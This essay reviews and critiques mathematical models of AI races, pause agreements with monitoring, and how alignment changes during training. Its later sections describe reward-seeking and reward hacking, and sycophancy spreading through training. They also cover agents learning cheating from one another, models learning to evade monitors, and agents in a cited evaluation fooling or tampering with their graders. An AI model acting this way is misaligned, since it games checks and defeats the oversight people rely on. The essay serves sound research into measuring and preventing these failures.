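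If v is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams end up working unsafely although all would be better off working safely, so regulation helps. Han and colleagues find that regulation does harm below 33%. In a long race, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, safe teams can win at risks that would favour unsafe ones in a short race.

The claim that regulation can do harm depends on how the model counts benefits. The model measures earnings per unit of time, so finishing sooner is a benefit in itself. If it counted the prize once, however long the race took, mutual safety would be better at any risk above zero. The model also counts only the racing teams' welfare, and a 30% chance of disaster might be acceptable to them but not to everyone else.

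### What people did in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race online and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, paired players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. The player who got further won a large prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 60% in one group and 90% in another.

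The theory predicts a clear difference between the groups. With a 60% maximum, starting with an unsafe move is an equilibrium strategy, while at 90% the only equilibrium among the four strategies considered is to start safe and then copy the rival. But the two groups played almost identically, and a separate measure of the players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers had registered both hypotheses in advance.

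They later added a group with a 10% maximum. Its members seem to have played unsafely somewhat more often, although one figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

The other findings are exploratory. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After rounds in which both players had played safe, players who were ahead tended to play safer, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which the player had made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimate had the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because everyone faced a rival.

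### A pause that gets harder to keep

Rivals that would stop only if the others stopped need to know whether the others have. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that with imperfect monitoring, such firms can end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give in. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines monitoring in a model where two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Gan finds that both would willingly keep the agreement for only the first 18.9 months.

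The model has four equations for a country's AI programme:

K = K₀e^(gt)

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^0.5

dS/dt = σy(s)

λ = (h(F) + k(F) dF/dt)e^(−S)

K is computing power, which doubles every six months. F is capability, which runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The share of compute spent on capability research is x, and φ is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Research capacity depends on the square root of compute, so it doubles only once a year.

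S is safety knowledge, which grows with s, the share of compute spent on safety. The hazard λ is the monthly danger of catastrophe. One part of it, h, comes from running systems with capability F, and the other, k, comes from advancing quickly. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to S, which cuts later hazard by 64%. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

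The follower's capability F_B grows through its own research and through diffusion, which means copying the leader:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

If the leader halts with a gap of G and the follower's own research adds a constant a per month, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower catches up more slowly near the end. A follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up if diffusion supplies 80% of its progress at first.

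During the pause, both capabilities stay fixed but compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats later has more chips to use. By month 24, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. Gan uses the catch-up time as the time the leader has to notice and respond.

### Why month 18.9

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. Monitoring produces m findings a month on average and costs each country 27m. A cheat escapes notice for w months with probability e^(−mw), and if it is caught, both countries race. Cheating doesn't pay if

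3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't pay more than that for monitoring, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
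| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

"Enough" monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is just high enough to make cheating a bad bet on average. If governments insisted that a cheat have no more than a 10% chance of success, monitoring would cost 5.2 at the very start, over three times the gain, and there would be no agreement.

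### One model's example becomes another's data

Gan's paper has a table that labels almost every input of the takeoff model by origin. The main ones, with the inputs to the game added, are:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| The same chance under safety regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project |
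| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project |
| Catch-up time if the leader halts | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumed |
| Rise in research productivity | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Diffusion rate, δ | 10.6% of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
| Safety learning rate, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Size of the hazard | | Fitted to the 75% |
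| Payoffs and monitoring cost | | Chosen |
| Time the follower has to answer a cheating leader | 12 months | Chosen |

The model is fitted to other people's judgements. The borrowed numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that its staff put together in about a week in 2026. They wrote that they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gave the 18 months, 75% and 40% "for the sake of example". The lag of four to eight months and the catch-up time of about a year were their own estimates for China. The calibration uses no measurements of the US or China, so the model's agreement with its targets is not evidence for the model.

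Gan acknowledges that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of national capabilities or risk. But someone who quotes month 18.9 from the abstract may not know that it is based on an example in a blog post. Other modellers have made very different assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

The 75% full-speed risk has no effect on the headline date because the game uses separate risks, which Gan chose to represent how governments see the stakes: 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. When Gan uses the risks that the takeoff model produces, 2.3% for a full pause and 80% for a race, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival cheat than start one, so its threat to respond isn't believable.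 If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a race is much safer, so the agreement is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

### How far the date moves

Gan's sensitivity analysis changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
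| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The time to answer a cheating leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The game stops applying at month 31.8. By then, the remaining pause is shorter than the time a cheater would need to catch up, so the leader restarts on schedule before the cheater could overtake it.

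The monitoring cost of 27 has no source, and nobody has measured the actual cost. The critical window is directly proportional to it. If the cost is above 47, no agreement can start. If it is below about 16.5, cooperation lasts for as long as the game applies. The "clock" in the title therefore runs out during this pause only if the cost is between these two values, which differ by roughly a factor of three.

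One assumption that matters as much as any of the numbers is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader waits out the full 36 months, restarts, and still reaches the final milestone first. Gan accepts that the cheating would not be decisive if winning meant finishing first.

The second is that a cheat secretly runs its whole normal research programme. Hiding a small part of it seems easier. A programme with a quarter of the compute would do half as much research of its own, which in these equations is the same as starting 12 months earlier. At month 24 it would need 8.61 months to catch up instead of 5.74, and the agreement would still hold.

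### What survives without the numbers

If both countries' capabilities stay fixed while their compute grows, the time needed to overtake gets shorter. This holds for any positive growth rate and any size of gap, as long as more compute speeds up research. It doesn't depend on the 75%, the 18 months or the payoffs. This is a useful warning to negotiators, because the visible gap between the countries wouldn't change.

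It is less certain that the agreement then fails, because Gan holds the cost of monitoring fixed. A 17% fall in that cost over two years would be enough to keep cooperation going at month 24. Negotiators could also remove the deadline by limiting the growth of compute, or require faster detection as the pause goes on.

It also seems safe to conclude that if a follower had been keeping pace partly by copying the leader, a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. How much longer depends on how much the follower copied, which is harder to know.

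### A model built from causal loops

Gan follows one mechanism and takes politics as given. In 2026, another group of researchers did nearly the reverse. They modeled AI governance with system dynamics, the method behind World3, by turning plain-English stories about cause and effect into feedback loops. In one loop, more capable AI harms more people, public anger leads to regulation, and regulation slows AI. In another, the industry's profits pay for lobbying against regulation.

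A smaller version has a clear threshold. Let C be AI capacity and L the strength of the limits on it. The simplest equations with the behaviour they describe are

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

The gap C − L changes at the rate a − b. If b is larger than a, limits catch up and capacity levels off. If b is smaller, capacity grows exponentially. Like Richardson's stability condition, this comparison of rates doesn't determine how high the level will be. If C starts at 1, L at 0 and a is 10% a year, capacity levels off at 3 when b is 15%, but at 11 when b is 11%.

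The full model is harder to check because it puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1, and a public anger of 0.4 has no measurable unit. Its builders had not yet done a sensitivity analysis. They also revised the causal links whenever the output seemed implausible, so their expectations helped to produce the output and it can't count as evidence. The builders mostly agree, and value the model for exposing vague ideas, which is what Hodges called an aid to thinking. Gan's model is narrower but easier to prove wrong.

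### What could be measured now

Some of Gan's inputs are observable in principle. Researchers can estimate the follower's lag by giving both countries' released models the same tests, though the lag between unreleased models may differ. Governments could count chips to find how fast compute is growing.

Diffusion is the hardest quantity to measure and one of the most important. Gan reports results for a case in which the follower gets less of its progress from copying but has the same six-month lag and the same speed at the start of the pause.

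| Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start, months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | Never starts |

At the start of the pause these followers have the same lag and speed, so neither measurement can distinguish them. Richardson's budget totals had the same identification problem. Separating copying from research would require observing how the follower responds when the leader slows down, tightens its security or stops releasing models. If the follower slows soon afterwards, it was probably copying.

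Detection time is easier to test because the test needs no rival. Inspectors could search for training runs that a cooperating company had hidden. Under Gan's model, they would have to find about 32% of such runs within a year at the start of a pause. By month 24, the average time to find one would have to fall from 31 months to 15. The same exercise would measure false alarms, which the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting verification before any agreement exists.

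No comparable test exists for the payoffs. Nobody can measure how much a government would give up for control of advanced AI, and the date is sensitive to that amount.

### What arms control could test

The history of arms control offers some evidence on whether agreements weaken with age. In Gan's model, they weaken as each side's hidden ability to break out grows. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, describes how age can also strengthen an agreement. States comply with the nuclear non-proliferation regime only as long as others do, and its track record makes them less uncertain about whether others are complying.

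Researchers could compare how often states broke agreements of different ages, separating cases where the means to cheat grew from cases where they didn't. Stocks of enriched uranium would be a reasonable stand-in for compute, since they shorten the time to a bomb. The sample would be small, and governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that such agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it could be too low.

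Response times may be the most useful thing to look up. A 1989 US government paper on verifying the START nuclear treaty treated collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. In Gan's example, cooperation ends about four months earlier for each month the leader needs to restart its programme. Past disputes over compliance could show how long governments took to respond after the first suspicious evidence.

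## Checking models of how AI alignment changes over time

In Gan's model of a pause, safety knowledge only accumulates, while other models also allow alignment to erode. The main ones appeared in 2026, too recently for anyone to score their forecasts. But their equations are short enough to analyze, and some researchers have started to measure how an AI system's behavior changes during training, so these models have a better chance of being properly tested than Richardson's did.

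### Alignment that needs upkeep

The simplest equation comes from economics. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI systems will do more work than people can afford to check, and that alignment drifts when nobody checks. They put alignment τ on a scale from 0 to 1 and write

dτ/dt = T × (1 − τ) − d × τ

T is the share of people's time that goes into steering and verifying AI systems. The drift rate d rises with the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify. With T and d fixed, verification restores a fraction T of the missing alignment per unit of time and drift removes a fraction d of the existing alignment, so alignment settles at T/(T + d).

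If T is 0.2 and d is 0.05, alignment settles at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. After a disturbance, the distance from 0.8 halves every 2.8 time units. If people then stop verifying, alignment halves about every 14 units, falling from 0.8 to 0.4 after about 14 units and to 0.2 after about 28.

More verification raises the steady level and more drift lowers it, whatever the values of T and d. Anyone who accepts the equation can trust these effects without data, but not the numbers, which nobody has measured.

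An alignment of 0.8 might mean that a system does what people intended in 80% of its tasks. But then a system that fails harmlessly in the other 20% would get the same score as one that steals data in that 20%. If someone instead measured the chance that two tasks in a row go as intended, either system would score 0.64, and a different equation would describe how the score changes over time.

The time unit is just as unclear. T is a share of time, but the equation uses it as a rate. One time unit is therefore the time full-time verification would take, without drift, to close 63% of the gap to full alignment. The half-life of 14 units is about three months if that unit is a week, and more than a century if it is a decade.

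The steady level also depends only on the ratio of T to d. With T at 0.02 and d at 0.005, alignment still settles at 0.8, but its half-life without verification is 139 units. Watching a stable system therefore can't show how fast it would decay without verification, which is another identification problem.

Earlier in the same paper, Catalini and colleagues use a different equation, in which drift removes a constant amount of alignment regardless of how much is left. If we ignore the alignment a system inherits from its training data and set safety work equal to T, the equation becomes dτ/dt = T − d. The table compares the two equations at T = 0.2.

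| Drift rate d | Drift proportional to alignment | Constant drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Settles at 0.80 | Rises to 1 |
| 0.15 | Settles at 0.57 | Rises to 1 |
| 0.25 | Settles at 0.44 | Falls to 0 |
| 1.00 | Settles at 0.17 | Falls to 0 |

Extra drift does gradual harm if drift is proportional, but if drift is constant, alignment stays perfect until drift exceeds verification and then disappears. A government would want to know which kind of drift it faced, and it could not find out by varying T and d within one equation.

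A developer could test the proportional-drift equation by continuing to train several copies of one model under the same pressure, with different amounts of human checking, and auditing them all in the same way. If d is 0.05, the equation implies steady alignment levels of 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 for T of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Two of the copies would be enough to fit the equation, and the developer could test it on the others. Stopping the checks on one copy would then let the developer measure the half-life of its alignment.

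Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, since a checker built like the system it checks may share its blind spots. They represent this risk by multiplying drift by a penalty much larger than 1. The worry is reasonable, but the equation does not fully support it. If AI checkers closed the measured gap completely, drift would be zero however large the penalty. The warning follows from the equation only if the gap still counts every task that people can't verify for themselves.

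### Alignment as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models natural selection among AI systems and finds that it can remove alignment and then drive the human population to zero. In the model, lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share weights and infrastructure, compete to multiply. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either uses a share c of its resources to help people or uses all of them to replicate.

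Helping puts copies at a disadvantage, but selection may not eliminate it straight away. With probability p per round, a shock hits every copy in the lineage at once, and the lineage then needs people to restore it. If people prefer to restore copies that helped them, helping makes the lineage more likely to be restored.

Suppose that people restore only helpful copies and that AI can't restore itself. If a share f of the copies help, the lineage's size after a shock is proportional to f, and its growth in a normal round is proportional to 1 − cf. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which depends on f through

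p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

This is largest when f = p/c. If shocks have a 2% chance per round and helping uses 10% of resources, 20% of copies help.

Mistakes by people and self-repair by AI both reduce this share. Let s be the probability that people restore a helpful copy and 1 − s the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let h be the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. Then

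f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative.

| People's accuracy, s | AI's self-repair, h | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

With these numbers, alignment disappears once people's accuracy falls below about 86%, or once AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can repair it. Self-repair might improve with technology. Even if it doesn't, it can matter more as the number of AI copies grows, if they share a fixed amount of human help.

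The model needs further assumptions to produce a decline of humanity. It assumes that helpful AI raises human population growth, unhelpful AI lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The human population then falls to zero if too few AI copies help, the harm from the rest can outweigh people's natural growth, and AI can outgrow people without their assistance. If help and harm are equally strong and their effects have no upper limit, more than half the copies must help to prevent this, so 20% would be far too few.

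Lo and Zhao assume the harm that causes the decline. "Unhelpful" means only that a copy spends its resources on replication. If this did not harm people, the human population would keep growing even with no alignment. People would also survive if AI couldn't restore itself, because a shrinking human population could not keep AI going.

Two other choices affect the result. Lo and Zhao note that p/c depends on how long a round is. If a round lasts three months instead of a year, and shocks stay as frequent per year, p falls from 2% to 0.5% and the greatest possible share of helpful copies falls from 20% to 5%. They also assume that copies act independently, which they accept is an approximation when several copies work together. Copies with the same weights might well act alike, for the same reason that they fail together. If they do, selection favours either complete alignment or none. Without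 self-repair, I get complete alignment at 99.5% accuracy and none at 99%, while independent copies give 19% to 20% at both.

Even someone who knew every parameter might not be able to predict the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same parameters and starting point but different shock timing, human growth won out within ten generations in 52% of runs.

It looks safer to conclude only that AI's dependence on people is not enough to keep it helpful, unless people direct their support to the systems that help. If all lineages share the benefits of a thriving human population, a lineage that contributes to those benefits gains no advantage over its rivals by doing so. The argument holds for any positive cost c and doesn't require a forecast of human survival.

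### The loss of human skill

Verification requires people who are good at it. Catalini and colleagues have a second equation in which experience grows through routine work and practice and fades at a constant rate, so it shrinks if AI takes over the routine work. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, build a whole model around this kind of loss. Leaving out outside help such as education, and combining some constants, their equations are

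dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

dQ/dt = cH − kuM

dM/dt = eQ − juM

H is human skill, Q is the quality of the data that people and AI produce, M is the capability of AI models, and u is the share of mental work that people hand over to AI. The amount of AI-generated content is proportional to uM, and this content lowers the quality of the data and of the models trained on it.

Wu and colleagues report a critical value of u. Below it, they find a stable state with high capability, and above it that state loses its stability and the system degenerates. The equations don't do this. For any fixed u above zero they are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, which is always stable. If every constant is 1, the equilibrium is:

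| Share handed to AI, u | Skill and data quality | Model capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Everything falls smoothly as u rises. Wu and colleagues located their threshold in a simulation by finding where steady data quality changed most sharply, but a smooth curve can also have such a point. The equations also imply that the damage is reversible, since the old equilibrium returns if u goes back to its earlier value.

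The loop isn't closed either, because M doesn't appear in the equation for H. If people handed over more work as AI models improved, u would depend on M, and a real threshold might be possible. Someone would have to specify how much more people would hand over, which is hard to guess.

The decline comes from assuming that using AI can only reduce skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, allow AI to improve human thinking as well as weaken it. With some parameter values, their model has no stable healthy state, but they call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis. The evidence they review is thin. In one experiment, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, and those who used a language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards. This result justifies further research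 but does not show that anyone permanently lost an ability. Wu and colleagues likewise present their equations as a conceptual framework they have not validated against data.

### How training spreads a trait

Training experiments are a better source of numbers. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training can also spread behaviors that the grader doesn't check for.

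For example, suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones agree with the user's suggestion. An update makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong answer 10% less likely. The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 40% to 33% + 9% = 42%, although the grader rewarded only correctness.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Let s be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. Then

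change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In the example it is 0.02. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained an open model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's hint, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. Every five updates, they used 512 other questions to measure how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. They did three runs at each level of hint accuracy, and the equation closely tracked the changes in this kind of sycophancy over 100 updates.

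This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation is true by definition. The close match shows that the sampling worked, but the equation has not forecast anything, since calculating ω requires the answer's probability after the update as well as before. Engel's figure for Iwo Jima also required information from the end of the battle.

The equation could become a forecast if we also assume that training raises each answer's probability in proportion to its reward. The trait should then grow in proportion to its covariance with reward, which researchers can measure before the update. The assumption might fail, because an update that makes one answer more likely also affects answers to other questions. To test the forecast, researchers could fit the constant of proportionality over the first 20 updates and predict the next 80. Comparing those predictions with a baseline in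 which the trait keeps its recent trend would show whether the equation helped.

Soubki and colleagues point out that training can't reinforce a trait that never appears, so a model's starting point also matters. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect and argues for paying attention to what a model is like before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

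### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

Researchers worry about traits such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that instead of the intended task. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, and they checked it on several models and training methods. *Physics of RL* presents a separate toy model, which leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

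Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 100 rounds of training, and each round makes whatever strategy it reinforces 1.1 times as common. Reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than the ordinary strategy for each kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, every round can reinforce both strategies equally, and reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds, each ordinary strategy is reinforced 10 times, while reward-seeking is reinforced all 100 times. Reward-seeking then grows by a factor of 1.1^90, about 5,300, relative to each ordinary strategy, and ends up about five times as common as any one of them.

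The toy model has a similar trade-off, in which enough variety can make up for a strategy being rare at the start. The arithmetic assumes that ordinary strategies don't carry over from one kind of task to another. If learning to solve problems honestly in mathematics also made a model more honest in programming, honesty would get the same advantage.

There is some direct evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions followed the grader's preference more.

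*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, the one other model in the record here, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The null result doesn't refute the original, because the study was one person's project during a course and o3 and Olmo differ in many ways. Still, the growth rate from o3's run shouldn't be used in a model of AI in general.

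### Cheating as a contagion

Alignment can also change after training if AI systems influence one another. Suppose researchers put AI agents into networks where neighbours can see each other's work, and find that 40% of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheat, compared with 2% of the rest.

Figures like these would invite a contagion model. If x is the share of agents that cheat, a simple one is

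dx/dt = (1 − x)(a + bx) − cx

where a is the rate at which honest agents start cheating by themselves, b is the effect of seeing others cheat, and c is the rate at which cheats become honest again. If a is tiny, cheating spreads from a small beginning when b is greater than c, much as an epidemic does.

These rates couldn't be worked out from the percentages alone. The 2% gives some information about a, but only if we know how long the agents ran. The 40% reflects b and c together, and it doesn't show how much influence a single neighbour has. If each agent in the 40% group had one cheating neighbour, the chance of copying a neighbour is about 40%. If each had three, and each neighbour independently had the same chance of being copied, that chance is only about 16%, since 1 − 0.84³ is about 0.41.

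The difference affects whether cheating spreads. Suppose four honest agents see each cheat's work. At 40%, each cheat creates 1.6 new ones and cheating spreads, while at 16% each creates about 0.6 and cheating dies out.

Neighboring agents might also cheat because they face similar temptations, in which case copying would not explain the whole gap between 40% and 2%.

A well-designed experiment could separate these possibilities:

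1. Choose the first cheats at random, so that similar tasks can't explain who cheats next.
2. Give honest agents zero, one, two or three cheating neighbours, and record when each agent first cheats.
3. Remove the cheating neighbours and record how long the habit lasts, which gives c.
4. Use these rates to publish a forecast for larger networks with different numbers of connections, before running them.

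The most informative networks would be those where the possible rates differ, such as networks in which four agents see each cheat's work. The baseline could assume the same share of cheats as in the small networks. If the model's predictions are no more accurate than this baseline, the equation adds nothing to the percentages.

### Keeping the measure fixed

All these tests need a measure of alignment that means the same thing at the end as at the beginning, but training can change what the measure means. Developers often use an automated monitor to catch cheating and penalise it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may not work later.

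For example, suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so the measured rate is 9%. After more training, the model cheats on 20% of tasks but the monitor catches only 40% of the cheating, so the measured rate falls to 8%. Anyone who fitted an alignment equation to these measurements would conclude that the penalties were working, even though cheating had doubled.

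The same problem affects the verification term in Catalini and colleagues' equation, which assumes that checking always restores alignment. But in Lo and Zhao's model, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Penalties that are too weak don't discourage bad behaviour, and ones that are too strong make evasion worthwhile.

Hu and colleagues propose confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. Researchers would still need to measure how much cheating remained. They could plant known cheats at each stage of training to estimate what share the monitor catches, then use that share to correct the measured rate of cheating. Planted cheats may be easier to spot than the ones a model invents, so the corrected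 rate could still be too low. Researchers could also keep a second monitor out of training altogether.

Measuring a trait from the model's internal activity has the same difficulty. The pattern of activity that represents the trait can shift as the model learns, and then the same reading means something different. Soubki and colleagues kept their measure constant by training only the layers above the one they measured, but ordinary training can change every layer.

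A capable system may also respond to the test itself. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If an audit of such agents finds a low rate of cheating, that might mean only that they recognised the audit.

### Whether the rates would carry over

These are serious problems, but researchers who study AI training have advantages that Richardson lacked. He had five annual budget totals for four nations in one arms race, which he could not rerun. A laboratory can train the same model repeatedly, change one condition at a time, and save a copy at every stage. It can also assign conditions at random, which would settle many of the disputes about cause and effect that Richardson's data left open.

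Repetition helps most with questions about one model and one training method. It helps less with the condition that Hodges and Dewar thought essential, that a system's structure stays constant. A rate estimated from a model with half a billion parameters may not apply to one a thousand times larger, just as coefficients from the Ardennes did not fit Kursk. The different results for o3 and Olmo 3 suggest that this is already a practical problem.

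Developers could test the equation each time they train a new model. They would fit the rates on the current model, publish a forecast of how common a trait will be at several points in the next model's training, and compare it with a simple forecast that the trait will follow the same path as before. If the forecast works for new runs of the old model but fails for its successor, the equation may still be useful for comparing training methods, but developers would have to measure its rates again for every generation. The gradual losses of alignment that Lo and Zhao describe take place over many generations, so a rate that fails after one generation couldn't be used to predict them.
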